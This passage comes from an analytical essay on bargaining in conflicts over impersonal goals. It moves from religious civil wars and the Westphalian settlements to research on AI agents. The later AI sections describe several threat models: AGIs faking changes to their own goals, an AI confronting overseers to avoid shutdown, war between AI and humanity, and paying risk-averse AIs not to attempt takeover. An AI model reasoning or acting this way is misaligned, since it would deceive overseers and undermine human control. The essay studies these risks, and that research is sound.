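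Rost and Gurses (2017) studied ethnic civil wars that began and ended between 1950 and 2006, and found that the closer the religious ties between the group in power and its main opponents, the less likely the peace was to last. Their findings don't support the claim, often made by politicians, that a shared faith helps. They argue that people politicise religion most in wars between groups of the same faith. Simmel collected stories of similar hostility, in which Lutherans preferred Papists to Calvinists. But the reason may be that two groups that fight in spite of a common faith probably have some other serious quarrel, which the common faith doesn't remove. Turks and Kurds in Turkey, for example, are mostly Sunni Muslims. Rost and Gurses still think that a skilled mediator might sometimes use shared values to bring opponents to an agreement.

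Researchers also disagree, fairly heatedly, about whether religion makes civil war more likely in the first place. Toft (2021), in *Getting Religion Right in Civil Wars*, presents a dataset in which wars centrally about religion have become more common since the end of the Cold War. Bormann, Cederman and Vogt (2024), in *Getting Religion Wrong*, welcome the data but question the prevailing view that political violence is more likely to break out along religious divisions. Both could be right, since more wars may now be about religion even if religious divisions are no more likely than linguistic ones to lead to violence. Coşgel, Miceli and Yıldırım (2016), in *Religion, Rulers, and Conflict*, describe earlier attempts to link a country's religious diversity to civil conflict as mixed and inconclusive. That would make sense if Svensson is right, because measures of diversity count who belongs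 to which faith and leave out what anyone is demanding.

### Polarization where the prize is public

Esteban and Ray theorize that a public prize is most dangerous in a country with two large, distant blocs, and a private prize in a country with many small groups. With Laura Mayoral, they tested this on 138 countries from 1960 to 2008. They divided the years into five-year periods and counted a country as in conflict during a period if fighting between its government and an armed group killed at least 25 people in any one of those years.

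Polarization and fractionalization are both linked to conflict, to a similar degree. Esteban and colleagues estimated that moving a country from the 20th to the 80th percentile of polarization, with everything else held at its average, raises the probability of conflict from about 13% to 29%. The same step in fractionalization, the chance that two people picked at random belong to different groups, raises it from 12% to 25%. For wars that killed at least 1,000 people in a year, the step in polarization raises the probability from under 3% to just under 10%, and the link with fractionalization becomes statistically weak. This suggests that the biggest wars look more like fights over public prizes than the small ones do.

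That inference is indirect because it deduces the nature of the prize from how the population is divided into groups. Esteban and colleagues also tested the theory more directly. They used a country's oil reserves as a proxy for a private prize and its degree of autocracy as a proxy for a public one, since an autocrat can impose his policies on everyone. As predicted, polarization increased conflict more where the prize was more public, and fractionalization increased it more where the prize was more private.

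How much this tells us about religion depends on what they measured. They had no data on how far apart groups were in what they wanted from the state, so they used language instead. On the tree of languages, which has up to 15 levels of branching, Spanish and Catalan share seven levels and Spanish and Basque share none. If s is the number of shared levels divided by 15, the distance between two groups is

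1 − s^0.05

This measure puts Basque speakers at a distance of 1 from Spanish speakers and Catalan speakers at a distance of about 0.04. It happens to fit the violence in Spain, where Basque separatists killed more than 800 people and Catalan separatists have mostly held marches. It fits Northern Ireland badly, because Catholics and Protestants there both speak English and so have a distance of 0.

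The test also misses wars between people of one ethnic group. Esteban and colleagues name China and Korea among the countries that have had conflict despite little polarization or fractionalization. Both fought civil wars over communism shortly before the data begin, and a count of ethnic groups could not have predicted those wars. The public prize in the test may be a state religion, but it may equally be control of the army or of a labour market, and Esteban and colleagues say they can't identify which.

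The estimates suggest that people in these conflicts give their group's gains about as much weight as their own, or even more. This may overstate how willing people are to sacrifice themselves because, as Esteban and colleagues point out, a group whose members all stay at home never gets into the data. The wars on record are the ones in which somebody had already persuaded or forced people to fight.

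### Deaths attributed to fanatics

*Long-term risks from ideological fanaticism* lists 116 events since 1800 that each killed more than 100,000 people, 266 million in all. The ten worst killed 181 million, and David Althaus and his co-authors judge that ideological fanaticism, their term for a mix of certainty, hatred and readiness to use any means, was a major driver of eight of them. The eight include the regimes of Stalin and Mao, and the Taiping Rebellion, in which a self-proclaimed messiah went to war to cleanse China of "demons". They attribute the other two mainly to greed (King Leopold's Congo) and rivalry between great powers (the First World War).

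They then sorted the larger events, which cover 95% of the deaths, by who did the killing. They attribute 69% of the deaths to fanatical actors and 16% to non-fanatical ones, which leaves about 15% in neither class. Totalitarian regimes account for 60% of the deaths, authoritarian ones for 30% and democracies for less than 3%.

Such totals depend heavily on judgement. Althaus and his co-authors counted only intentional killing. They included the Ukrainian famine of the 1930s, because Stalin seems to have made it worse on purpose, but left out the famines of British India (25 to 30 million deaths) and Mao's Great Leap Forward (around 30 million). They also left out the Atlantic and Arab slave trades, which each killed more than 15 million people, because most of those deaths came before 1800. They split the Second World War into three events. For the Taiping Rebellion, they counted deaths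 from hunger and disease, which they think were about half the total. They say they aren't historians and that many of their classifications are uncertain.

Most of these choices matter little. Adding both sets of famines would lower the fanatical share from 69% to about 66% if the Great Leap Forward counts as fanatical, and to about 56% if it doesn't. Adjusting for world population would put the Napoleonic Wars in the top ten, leaving seven fanatical cases instead of eight. The uncertainty about how many people died is larger than the effect of any of these choices. Leader Maynard (2022), in *Ideology and Mass Killing*, estimates that mass killings have killed between 80 and 200 million people since the start of the twentieth century.

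The more serious problem is how deaths are attributed to fanaticism. Althaus and his co-authors count all of an atrocity's victims as deaths from fanaticism if fanaticism was among its few most important causes. But they also say that power-seeking and competition between groups were present in essentially every atrocity, so the same rule could attribute nearly 100% of the deaths to power-seeking. The 69% figure is therefore the share of deaths that occurred in atrocities where they consider fanaticism a major cause, not the share that would have been avoided without fanaticism.

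Their definition also makes the result somewhat easier to get. One of the three marks of a fanatic is readiness to use brutal violence, which anyone who organises a massacre has. Althaus replied to a charge of circularity by pointing out that people can kill deliberately for strategy, plunder or megalomania, and that they had coded some killers as non-fanatical. That answers the simple form of the charge. But nobody has counted the movements that were just as certain and hateful and never killed many people, and that number would be useful to know.

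Readers who replied to the essay online raised two further objections. One reader argued that a magic wand against fanaticism would stop the next Hitler but not the next Genghis Khan. The Mongols were religiously tolerant, and they killed on an enormous scale because they had found a way of fighting that others couldn't match. European colonists likewise had better weapons than the people whose land they took. On this view, imbalances of power cause the killing, and just as many people would have died without ideology. The same reader did blame ideology for killings like Stalin's Great Purge, which gained the state nothing.

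Althaus answered that imbalance makes costly wars less likely, because they happen between well-matched opponents, while a hopelessly weaker side gives in. He cited the years from about 1990 to 2015, when the United States had no rival and wars between states were rare. In Fearon's bargaining model, a lopsided contest is no harder to settle than an even one. But the model assumes that the stronger side wants something the weaker can hand over. The Jews of occupied Europe had nothing to offer that the Nazis would have accepted in exchange for leaving them alive. Imbalance makes a massacre possible, and whether it happens depends on what the stronger side wants, so I see no need to choose between the two explanations.

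The other objection was that liberal ideologies have also led to mass killing. A sociologist from Indonesia pointed to the massacres of 1965 and 1966, in which the army and its allies killed between 500,000 and a million supposed communists, with encouragement and intelligence from Western governments that claimed to stand for freedom. Althaus agreed about the facts but blamed fanatical anti-communism, which he called a failure of liberal democracies to live up to their principles. Another reader noted that communists say much the same about Stalin. Althaus replied that the CIA had to hide such operations from Congress because they broke the system's own rules, whereas a ruling party that crushes its class enemies is following its doctrine. That difference is real, but if liberals who help with a massacre are classed as fanatics for that reason, liberalism will never be blamed for one.

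These figures bear only indirectly on the question of impersonal goals. Ethnic nationalists, who did a large part of the killing, wanted land and dominance for their own people, and most of the victims were never party to any negotiation. The record gives some support to Simmel's claim that people who fight for a cause have no mercy, but it has little to do with whether two armed believers can reach a settlement.

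### Causes that pay

Leaders may use a cause for personal gain, and sincere believers may also want their neighbours' land. Eswaran (2021), in *Isolating the Roles of Religion, Ethnicity, and Political Ideology in Mass Atrocities*, models such motives together. The killers in his model want territory, and a sense of "us" and "them" adds to that motive. In a model like this, religion and land are not rival explanations for a massacre, because killers who want land mind less about how they get it when they see the people living there as heretics. In data for 1800 to 2020, he finds that religion, ethnicity and political ideology are all associated with mass atrocities, and that religion is a stronger motivator than ethnicity.

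Leaders can also benefit from a cause without believing in it. Toft attributes part of the rise in religious civil wars to outbidding, in which politicians who fear for their position compete to look more devout than their rivals. Such a leader will turn down a compromise he privately likes because a rival would call him a traitor for accepting it. Outsiders cannot distinguish his refusal from zeal. Outbidding works only if enough of his followers care about the cause, so a leader's cynicism does not prove that the cause is a pretext for everyone involved.

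The Thirty Years' War (1618 to 1648) was only partly about religious doctrine. It began when Protestant nobles in Bohemia rose against a Catholic king. Lutheran Saxony helped the Catholic emperor put them down and received the province of Lusatia in return. Catholic France, whose chief minister was a cardinal, paid Lutheran Sweden to fight the emperor and later joined in. Doctrine alone can't explain these alliances, but it probably helps explain why the emperor Ferdinand II, when he was winning in 1629, ordered Protestants to give back the church lands they had taken since 1552. The order frightened even some Catholic princes and gave neutral Protestants a reason to fight him.

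### Places that nobody can halve

A holy place is the clearest example of a stake that believers say they can't divide. In *War on Sacred Grounds* (2009), the political scientist Ron Hassner attributes this to three beliefs about such places. Believers see a holy place as a single whole, so half of it isn't worth half as much to them. They think it has exact boundaries, so they can't give up even a strip at the edge. And they think it is unique, so no other place or payment can replace it.

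These beliefs make the usual tools of diplomacy useless or counterproductive. At Camp David in July 2000, Israeli and Palestinian negotiators deadlocked over the platform in Jerusalem that Jews call the Temple Mount and Muslims the Haram al-Sharif. Proposals around that time included giving one side sovereignty over the surface and the other sovereignty over what lay beneath. Hassner thinks the politicians went wrong by treating the site as a difficult piece of real estate and not involving the religious authorities who could say what believers needed from it.

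Those authorities can sometimes change what the faith requires. When Israel captured the site in 1967, its defence minister, Moshe Dayan, left the Muslim authorities to run it, and the chief rabbis ruled that Jews must not set foot there because nobody could perform the rites of purification any longer. Observant Jews could honour the Mount by staying off it and Muslims by praying there, without either group having to consider it less holy. The arrangement lasted for decades at a site where a halfway compromise had no chance, though it has weakened as more rabbis have come to permit visits.

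Force can also divide what believers call indivisible. In Hebron, Jews and Muslims both revere the building over the tomb of Abraham. After a Jewish settler murdered 29 Muslims at prayer there in 1994, the Israeli authorities partitioned the building, and each faith now has all of it to itself on ten days a year. In the Church of the Holy Sepulchre in Jerusalem, six Christian churches share the space under rules laid down by the Ottoman sultans, and their monks still occasionally fight over who may sweep which step. No party at either site regards the division as just. The divisions hold because somebody stronger enforces them, as one would expect from Powell's argument about indivisible stakes.

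### Augsburg, Nantes and Westphalia

The European wars of religion ended in settlements between people who each wanted everyone to worship in the right way. The three famous settlements divided territories, buildings and offices without deciding who was right.

| Settlement | What it divided | What it left undivided | How long it lasted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Augsburg, 1555 | The territories of the Holy Roman Empire, between Catholic and Lutheran rulers | Worship within most territories; the great bishoprics | 63 years, until war in 1618 |
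| Nantes, 1598 | Places of worship, law courts and fortified towns in France | The crown, which stayed Catholic | 87 years, until Louis XIV revoked it in 1685 |
| Westphalia, 1648 | Church property and rights of worship, fixed as they stood in 1624 | The Habsburgs' own lands, mostly reserved for Catholics | 158 years, until the Empire dissolved in 1806 |

At Augsburg, the princes of the Empire agreed that each secular ruler could choose between Catholicism and Lutheranism for his own territory. Subjects who disliked his choice could sell their property and leave. The agreement in effect divided one large public prize into many small ones. Saxony and Bavaria each still had one religion that everyone there lived under, but Saxons no longer had to fight Bavarians over religion. The peace did not help believers who cared about the faith of every parish in Germany, or Calvinists, whom it excluded.

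The bishoprics were the weak point in the princes' division of the Empire, because a prince-bishop was both a priest and a ruler. The Catholics insisted that any bishop who turned Protestant must give up his office and his lands, but the Protestants never accepted the rule. In 1582 the archbishop of Cologne, who had fallen in love and wanted to marry, converted and tried to keep his territory. Cologne had one of the seven votes that elected the emperor, and Protestants already held three of the others, so a Protestant archbishop could have given them the power to choose the next emperor. Bavarian and Spanish troops drove him out.

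France had only one crown, and it could not be divided. Henry IV had given up his own Protestantism to secure the throne. After eight wars in 36 years, he let Protestants worship in public in specified places, though not in Paris, opened public offices to them and set up courts with judges of both faiths. He also let them hold about 150 towns as refuges, many with garrisons that he paid for. Protestants had little trust in a royal promise alone because they remembered the St Bartholomew's Day massacre of 1572, when thousands of Protestants died after a royal wedding had brought their nobility to Paris.

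Louis XIII besieged the strongest of these towns until it surrendered, and in 1629 he took away the Protestants' right to hold any of them but left them free to worship. For the next 56 years, that freedom depended on the crown's goodwill. When Louis XIV revoked the edict, perhaps 200,000 Protestants left France illegally, often without their property. They could have stayed by converting, so they clearly didn't put money first. But they left so that they could worship in the way they thought right, and most no longer hoped to make the rest of France do the same. By then their goal was closer to that of Hume's traveller, who can pass others on a broad highway, than to that of the believer who wants the whole town.

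The negotiators at Westphalia seem to have learned from Augsburg. They ruled that church property and public worship in most of the Empire should stay as they had been on 1 January 1624. A ruler who converted could no longer make his subjects convert too, so there was much less reason to fight over a ruler's religion. When the elector of Saxony turned Catholic in 1697 to become king of Poland, Saxony stayed Lutheran and nobody went to war over it. The negotiators also gave Calvinists legal standing and arranged that when a religious question came before the Empire's assembly, Catholics and Protestants would meet separately and then have to reach agreement, so neither side could outvote the other.

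The signatories went further for the bishopric of Osnabrück, where they had a Catholic bishop and a Lutheran prince take turns ruling. Fearon thought that nothing about a throne prevents rivals from alternating on it, and the two confessions did so until 1802, after fighting for thirty years. Pope Innocent X declared the religious terms void, but the signatories had expected this and agreed beforehand to ignore him.

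The Peace of Augsburg and the Edict of Nantes appear to have been truces between parties who still wanted everyone to worship their way but had stopped expecting to get it. A side that had given up that goal should have kept to the settlement even once it was strong enough to break it. Instead, Ferdinand II issued the Edict of Restitution in 1629, and Louis XIV revoked the Edict of Nantes in 1685. In the preamble to Nantes, Henry IV had expressed regret that it had not yet pleased God for his subjects to worship in one form. The truces were still worth having, because each gave people two generations or more of something better than full-scale religious war.

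Westphalia is harder to interpret, because afterwards no side in the Empire became strong enough to try to overturn the settlement. France and Sweden had also guaranteed the treaty and could use any breach as a reason to invade. Some of the old aims survived. In 1731 the archbishop of Salzburg ordered the Protestants out of his lands, and about 20,000 people had to leave. In Heidelberg, a wall divided the Church of the Holy Spirit between Calvinists in the nave and Catholics in the choir. In 1719 the Catholic elector seized the whole building. Protestant rulers elsewhere in Germany retaliated by closing Catholic churches, and he gave the nave back and moved his court to Mannheim. The two congregations went on worshipping on either side of the wall. It came down for good in 1936, and by then probably few people in Heidelberg wanted to fight about it.

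## What is known about AI agents with opposed goals

An AI agent, a program that pursues a goal through a series of actions, could fight for an impersonal goal in two ways. It might have such a goal itself, perhaps one its developers never intended, like the machine in Yudkowsky's example whose only goal is to make paperclips. Or it might faithfully serve a principal (the person or organisation it acts for) who wants everyone to worship rightly or every forest left standing.

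The paperclip machine and the faithful servant would weigh the harm from a conflict differently. The paperclip machine has no reason to avoid casualties or damage unless they interfere with making paperclips. The servant gives each harm the weight its principal would give it, so if he would give up a province to save his sons, it should offer the province. But like Simmel's attorneys and trade-union delegates, the servant has nothing of its own to concede, and if its principal never told it which points he would drop, it may hold out on them.

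A faithful AI also makes it easier to start a fight. In Esteban and Ray's model, a large conflict needs people who will take part for others' sake, or someone who can pay or force them to. A sect leader with ten thousand copies of an obedient AI doesn't need to recruit ten thousand believers, and none of the copies will leave the fighting to the others.

Most of what researchers know about either kind of agent is theoretical. The experiments use language models, which were trained on a great deal of writing about how people quarrel and may be imitating it.

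### Why capable agents might still fight

In *When does technical work to reduce AGI conflict make a difference?* (2022), Clifton, Martin and DiGiovanni asked whether artificial general intelligences (AGIs), meaning AI systems with broadly human abilities or better, would get into wars that all of them would rather have avoided. Even agents who reason perfectly can end up in such wars because of private information or the inability to make binding promises, two of Fearon's causes of war. They add a third cause, miscoordination, in which agents commit to demands before they know what the other side has committed to, and the demands may turn out to be incompatible.

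*An AGI Modifying Its Utility Function in Violation of the Orthogonality Thesis* (Miller, Yampolskiy and Häggström, 2020) gives an example of how an agent could gain in bargaining by changing its own goals. Two agents must agree on how to split $100 or get nothing. One of them alters its goals so that it would find any share below $80 intolerable. A flexible opponent that sees this will probably let it have $80. If both agents have made the same change, they cannot agree and get nothing.

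Suppose, to take the example further, that two flexible agents split the money evenly and that everyone meets opponents at random. A flexible agent then gets $50 from another flexible agent and $20 from a committed one, while a committed agent gets $80 or nothing. If a fraction s of the population is committed, committing pays when

80(1 − s) > 50(1 − s) + 20s

which means when s is below 0.6. Once 60% have committed, 36% of meetings end with nothing, and the average agent gets $32 instead of the $50 it would have got if everyone had stayed flexible. Greater intelligence wouldn't prevent this, because each agent is already making the best choice it can, given what the others are likely to do.

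### Inspectable copies and a shared successor

AIs might be much better than people at overcoming the other two causes. Clifton and his co-authors suggest that an AGI could let its opponent examine a copy of it to verify what the AGI wants and has committed to. If full disclosure is too dangerous, for example because it would reveal a secret weapon, the two sides could let their copies inspect each other and report back only what a bargain requires.

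The two AGIs could also build a successor together and hand power to it. Its goal would be to carry out their treaty, so neither would have to trust the other's promises afterwards. People who discuss AI conflict call this a value handshake.

The successor's goal matters a great deal. In another of Miller and colleagues' examples, a paperclip maximiser and a thumbtack maximiser form an alliance, and each changes its goals to weight paperclips and thumbtacks equally. If both goals are linear in resources, such an agent would put all the metal into whichever product took slightly fewer resources to make. The original paperclip maximiser might still accept this beforehand, since an even chance of all the metal is better than an even chance of what a war would leave. If it wants a guaranteed half, the treaty has to divide the metal explicitly.

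The allies then meet a third AGI, which loves thumbtacks, hates paperclips and threatens war unless they adopt its goals. The extra thumbtacks are worth more than the lost paperclips by the allies' new half-and-half standard, so they agree. The former paperclip maximiser now wants to rid the universe of paperclips, although it agreed to every step. It could have protected itself by refusing in advance any later change that would be a loss by its original goal, but its ally would then have had less reason to trust it.

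Miller and colleagues think an AGI would alter its goals only if three conditions hold: it expects the change to serve its present goal, it cares how other agents will treat it, and they can at least partly observe its goals. The last condition is the hardest to satisfy. An AGI does best if it only appears to have changed, so other agents will look for hidden code that could switch it back to its old goal. Being unable to deceive can also put an agent at a disadvantage. If other agents don't know whether its castle is weak, and they know it can't lie, they can infer the weakness from its silence.

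Clifton and his co-authors give several reasons why these methods might fail. Early AGIs might be able to start a destructive war before they can build a successor or examine an opponent's workings. Even if they can do both, making themselves transparent may take too long in a race. Some civilisations might be so complex that others could only find out how willing they are to fight by running resource-intensive simulations of them. Partial progress could also make things worse, because an agent that can make slightly more credible commitments may make more threats. These methods also don't remove the risk of incompatible commitments, though agents might reduce it by agreeing beforehand on what to do if their demands clash.

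### Preferences that training might select for

Being able to reach an agreement doesn't help if the parties would rather fight. Clifton et al. call preferences "conflict-prone" if they shrink the range of outcomes an agent prefers to conflict. Examples include spite, an appetite for risk, and unforgivingness. An unforgiving agent would rather punish an opponent indefinitely than accept anything but its own preferred settlement.

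Spite could arise if developers train agents against each other and keep those that do best relative to their opponents. Suppose an agent can give up 1 point to make its only rival lose 3. It shouldn't do so if its reward depends only on its own score, but it gains 2 points by doing so if its reward is its score minus the rival's. In the war over a province's churches, this second reward corresponds to k = 1, the point at which sides that ignored personal losses had nothing to gain from peace.

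The pressure to harm rivals should be weaker in large groups. If the reward is the agent's score minus the average score of 99 rivals, taking 3 points from one of them lowers the average by only about 0.03, so an agent that gives up a point to do it lowers its own reward. Clifton and his co-authors compare such training to evolution, in which biologists have studied how spite and aggression towards outsiders can spread. They don't measure spite in any trained system, and an agent that learned to harm rivals in a tournament might behave differently outside one.

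An AI could instead pick up such preferences from people. If its developers train it on human choices, it might mistake the biases in those choices for things people want. This is a particular risk for an AI that serves its principal faithfully, because it might pursue a feud on his behalf that he would have regretted on reflection.

### War between AI and humanity

Clifton and his co-authors mostly discuss conflict among AGIs. In *Will AI and Humanity Go to War?*, the philosopher Simon Goldstein applies the bargaining model to a conflict between AI systems and humans of roughly equal power. He assumes that their goals conflict, and explains why they fight without relying on hatred or irrationality.

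One problem is that humans and AIs may disagree about who would win a war between them. Tests of AI capabilities are a poor guide to either side's chances of winning, nobody has fought such a war, and humans who assume AIs will always be docile may put their own chances at 100%. Another is that AIs are likely to grow stronger, perhaps in sudden jumps or by improving themselves, so humans couldn't trust them to keep a bargain they had made while weak.

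A numerical version shows how a concern for the future affects this. Suppose humanity would have a 70% chance of winning a war now and a 20% chance in the next period. War destroys a fifth of the resources in both periods, and the later period's resources are worth F times as much as the present ones. If humanity fights now, it can expect

0.7 × 0.8 × (1 + F) = 0.56(1 + F)

If humanity waits, it can have at most everything now and 0.36F later, because the AIs will then be able to demand 0.64F. Humanity therefore does better by attacking if F is more than 2.2. People who cared only about their own lifetimes might give the later period little weight and keep the peace, while people who cared equally about all future generations would have a stronger reason to start a preventive war.

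Goldstein's most original argument concerns how such a war might escalate. Human enemies can often limit a war without negotiating because they recognise the same stopping points, such as a river, a border or the distinction between soldiers and civilians. In his example game, each side gets 0.4 if both limit the war and 0.1 if neither does. If only one side limits it, that side gets nothing and the other gets 0.3. Each side should therefore limit the war only if it thinks the other is more than 50% likely to do the same. There may be no AI civilians, cities or prisoners that humans could spare in return for AIs sparing human ones.

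His remedies include measuring AI capabilities better, limiting how fast they grow, giving AIs property rights so that they can trade with people, and giving them a territory, perhaps Antarctica. A territory would give AIs a border to respect and something to lose. This might satisfy an AI that wanted a fixed amount of something, but if an AI cared about how the whole world was arranged, its goal would give it no reason to stop at the border.

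### Death, loyalty, honour and linear values

An AI agent may lack several of the motives that restrain people from fighting, and several that drive them to it.

**Fear of death** is probably the clearest difference. If a thousand copies share a goal, losing one copy matters about as much as losing a tool, so threatening that copy achieves little. In the example of the churches, removing personal losses halved the range of possible settlements. But deleting every copy would defeat the goal, and a capable agent would probably go to great lengths to prevent that. *Formal Analysis of AGI Decision-Theoretic Models and the Confrontation Question* (2026) models an AI that chooses whether to confront its human overseers. Short-sighted agents don't, even when the risk of shutdown is considerable, because they care too little about the future. A very patient agent may confront them over a small risk.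 Patience can therefore partly replace a survival instinct in an agent that doesn't fear death.

**Loyalty to a group** leads people to sacrifice themselves for comrades and sometimes to harm their own cause rather than help the other side. An AI that wanted only paperclips would side with whoever made more of them. Present-day language models sometimes show favouritism. In *Why LLM Agents Favor Their Group*, Chen (2026) tested where it comes from, using fifteen OpenAI models and three Claude models from Anthropic in about 4,400 small societies. In the main experiments, eight agents in two arbitrarily named groups shared out points for ten rounds, and each then made a series of separate decisions. Chen measured favouritism as the number of points out of ten that an agent gave to a member of its own group, minus the number it gave to an outsider.

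When the agent lost nothing by giving points away, a group label alone typically produced about 6 points of favouritism. When the agent could keep the points instead, the label's effect fell to about 2, and what the agent had seen its group do mattered more, adding roughly 3.5 to 8 points on 11 of the 15 OpenAI models. Favouritism nearly disappeared when Chen rewrote the history to show the groups treating each other equally, and the agent favoured outsiders when the history showed its own group doing so. Three of the newest models (GPT-6 Astra, Claude Sonnet 5.5 and Claude Opus 5.5) split the points almost evenly after ordinary play, though Astra responded strongly to an invented history of polarised groups.

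This favouritism looks more like conformity than devotion. Chen's finding also casts some doubt on earlier studies that used gifts the giver lost nothing by making. *When Agents See Humans as the Outgroup* (2026) used a similar task to test for bias against people. If agents give up nothing in such a task, their favouritism is weak evidence of how they would behave in a real conflict.

Honour makes some people angrier when an offer improves. Without it, an AI that held a shrine sacred would have no reason to resent an offer of a billion dollars, and would judge the offer by how many shrines the money could protect. It might also ignore the symbolic concessions that softened absolutists in the West Bank and Gaza, so negotiators would lose a way to calm a conflict without giving up much. However, an AI could still adopt something like honour as a strategy. Miller and colleagues cite the AI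 researcher Steve Omohundro's suggestion that an agent might deter attackers by adding to its goals a desire for revenge, even at a loss to itself.

Of the differences between AIs and people, **linear values** are the most likely to make conflict worse. An AI that values each additional paperclip as much as the last might never have enough, so it would accept fewer settlements and have fewer possible trades than most people.

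*Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (2025) points out that AI agents may often meet others built on the same model. An agent that expects its near-copy to reason as it does may conclude that if it attacks, it will be attacked. This could restrain both agents even if their goals are opposed, provided that they choose by the same reasoning. Human enemies almost never have this restraint, and it would not protect a human facing either agent.

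### Experiments with language-model agents

*Realistic threat perception drives intergroup conflict* (Abdurahman, Karimi-Malekabadi and colleagues, 2025) reports the closest experiment to a test of impersonal against self-regarding motives. The experiment placed 25 language-model agents, divided into two groups, in a simulated town for three days. The agents received constant reminders of whether the other group threatened their safety and resources, and whether it threatened their values and traditions. Each of the four combinations had its own simulation.

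Material threats increased hostile actions more than threats to values did, with coefficients of 0.33 and 0.16 on the logarithmic scale of the statistical model. Threats to values made a difference only when there was no material threat. Friendly contact, which arose without prompting, reduced later hostility by more than either threat raised it (−0.46), but this comparison is rough because the units differ.

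Abdurahman and colleagues also found a pattern of activity inside the model that accompanied hostile replies. Strengthening it raised the average hostility of the model's answers from 1.6 to 4.4 on a five-point scale. Statements about threatened values activated this pattern at least as strongly as statements about threatened safety, yet they led to fewer hostile acts in the town. Measuring a model's internal state may therefore be a poor way to predict which agents will fight.

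The result is consistent with Varaine and colleagues' finding that personal gain produces more conflict than sacrifice. But it is weak evidence about impersonal goals, because "your traditions are threatened" and "you are physically threatened" both refer to the agent's own group. The reminders also stated that the agents strongly felt threatened, so the experiment supplied the emotion as well as the danger.

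Other experiments instruct or train agents to respond to conflict in a particular way. In *CC-Mediation* (2026), agents with clashing values, such as religion and science, hold short conversations for a mediator to work on. The agents are stubborn because they are instructed never to change their values or use phrases such as "You've convinced me", though they may change the subject. *Learning to Negotiate* (2026) instead trains agents with 25 pairs of opposed personas to agree on one plan, and a separate judge decides whether they have. One persona maximises personal gain, while others want the cheapest option or respect for tradition. The personas differ in too many ways for a comparison between them to isolate the effect of selfishness.

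Models may also have habits from training that hide the effect of any goal. *Strategic Tradeoffs Between Humans and AI in Multi-Agent Bargaining* (2025) found that agents based on GPT-4o, a 2024 model, did about as well as people overall but tended to make concessions to get their offers accepted, while people insisted on fairness. Such a model might settle almost any dispute, whatever cause the experimenter gave it. Instructing a model to be selfless doesn't guarantee that it will be, since in *When Ethics and Payoffs Diverge* (2025), models often dropped the moral choice when it went against their own interests, even though the prompt made the moral context explicit.

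### Making threats harmless and deals attractive

Some researchers are trying to design agents that would be safer opponents. One approach is to give an agent a surrogate goal, a harmless extra goal that draws threats away from what matters. Suppose that Bob's AI treats a threat to simulate clouds exactly as it treats a threat to hurt Bob. Alice can then get just as much by threatening to simulate clouds as by threatening Bob, and if the negotiation fails, she simulates clouds instead of hurting him. *Implementing surrogate goals for safer bargaining in LLM-based agents* (2026) introduces four ways to give language-model agents a surrogate goal. Its test scenarios include pointless threats that target neither the surrogate goal nor the original one. These help show whether an agent has learned the right reaction or gives in to anything that sounds like a threat.

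A more ambitious proposal is to change how much an AI wants. Thornley and MacAskill (2026), in Forethought's *Risk-Averse AIs*, consider an AI that wants paperclips and thinks it has a 50% chance of taking over the universe. If its values are linear, humans would have to offer it more than half the universe to keep it from trying. They recommend training AIs so that resources quickly lose value as they accumulate, with a utility function such as

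u(w) = 1 − e^(−αw)

where w is the AI's wealth in dollars and α sets how averse it is to risk. However rich the AI gets, its utility never exceeds 1. If it thinks a rebellion would succeed with probability p, and that humans would pay what they promised with probability q, it prefers a payment of x dollars when

q(1 − e^(−αx)) > p, or x > −(1/α) ln(1 − p/q)

If α is 0.01 and the AI puts its chance of winning (p) at 50% and its chance of being paid (q) at 51%, a payment of about $394 is enough, or roughly 10 cents a day when spread over time. If the AI is 90% sure of being paid, about $81 is enough. No sum is enough if q is no higher than p, so the scheme depends on the AI trusting that it will be paid, and it fails if the AI is nearly certain it would win.

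The scheme could cost less if copies of an AI care as much about each other's money as about their own, because 10 cents a day would then satisfy all of them together. If each copy cares only about its own money, humans must pay every one.

But peace can also be a gamble for an AI with impersonal goals. An AI that cares about the total number of paperclips in the world can't be sure how many there will be after it makes peace, so taking control might look safer. Thornley and MacAskill calculate that slightly higher pay would outweigh this. Their calculation doesn't address an AI that objects to what humans do with the rest of the world's resources. 10 cents a day might not satisfy such an AI, just as a comfortable income won't satisfy someone who thinks the neighbouring province is teaching heresy.

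The utility function also has an upper limit but no lower limit. At α = 0.01, an agent would pay about $91 to avoid a 1% chance of losing $500, although the average loss is $5. Such an agent would be easy to extort. If it were equally risk-averse about human welfare, it might do something drastic to prevent a tiny chance of a terrible future. Thornley and MacAskill warn that it might even drive humanity extinct. They advise companies not to give this kind of risk aversion to an agent whose only aim is to maximise welfare.

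Dhoot, Pandey and colleagues (2026), in *Character Training for Risk-Averse Agents*, tried to make four open models, two Qwen and two Gemma, risk-averse. They wrote short first-person descriptions of a risk-averse character and trained each model to answer as it would if given one. They trained the models on 960 open-ended situations and left out the multiple-choice gambles they used for testing.

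When Dhoot and colleagues changed the format of the decisions, the best versions of the two Qwen models made the intended choice 90% and 95% of the time on average, compared with 46–57% for models trained directly on the gambles. But on Gemma, the direct methods did as well or better. All four models also developed a stronger preference for immediate rewards, which was unintended.

In the Gemma models, the new caution about money carried over strongly to computing time, but more weakly to saving lives. A developer may want this pattern in an assistant that advises hospitals, but it also suggests that an AI could become cautious about its own resources while remaining willing to gamble for a cause.

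In a discussion of *Risk Averse AIs* on the Effective Altruism Forum, one reader objected that nobody knows how to give a superintelligence any chosen preference, and that if we did, we could give it good goals instead. Thornley and MacAskill argue that risk aversion is an easier target, because developers can calculate the right choice in a gamble and many degrees of caution would be good enough. Their argument is plausible for choices about hundreds of dollars, but no one can safely test whether it holds when an AI has a real chance to take over.

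### The missing experiment

None of these experiments varies whether an agent's goal is impersonal or self-regarding while holding the stakes fixed, and no other published experiment appears to do so. A small one wouldn't be difficult to run. Two agents could negotiate over 100 hectares of forest, with the same numbers as in the war over churches. If they failed to agree, a fifth of the forest would burn and each agent would have an even chance of winning the rest. Each would also suffer a harm that, if it cares about itself, it counts as equal to losing 10 hectares.

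Half the agents would want to control hectares themselves. The rest would want the forest managed the way they thought was right, whoever managed it. In each half, some agents would also lose half a point for every hectare on the other side. If the agents acted consistently on these goals, the smallest share of the forest each would accept should be as follows.

| Agent's goal | Doesn't mind what the other side holds | Minds it half as much as losing its own |
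|---|---|---|
| Self-regarding | 30% | 40% |
| Impersonal | 40% | 47% |

The cost must come from resources the agent can't use for its cause, such as a fee from an account it can't spend on forests. Otherwise, agents with the impersonal goal would have a reason to count the cost. In a second round, the experimenter could offer each agent a deal in which its opponent manages the land exactly as the agent wishes and takes the credit. Agents with the impersonal goal should accept, and if they don't, the experimenter has probably given them some other kind of goal.

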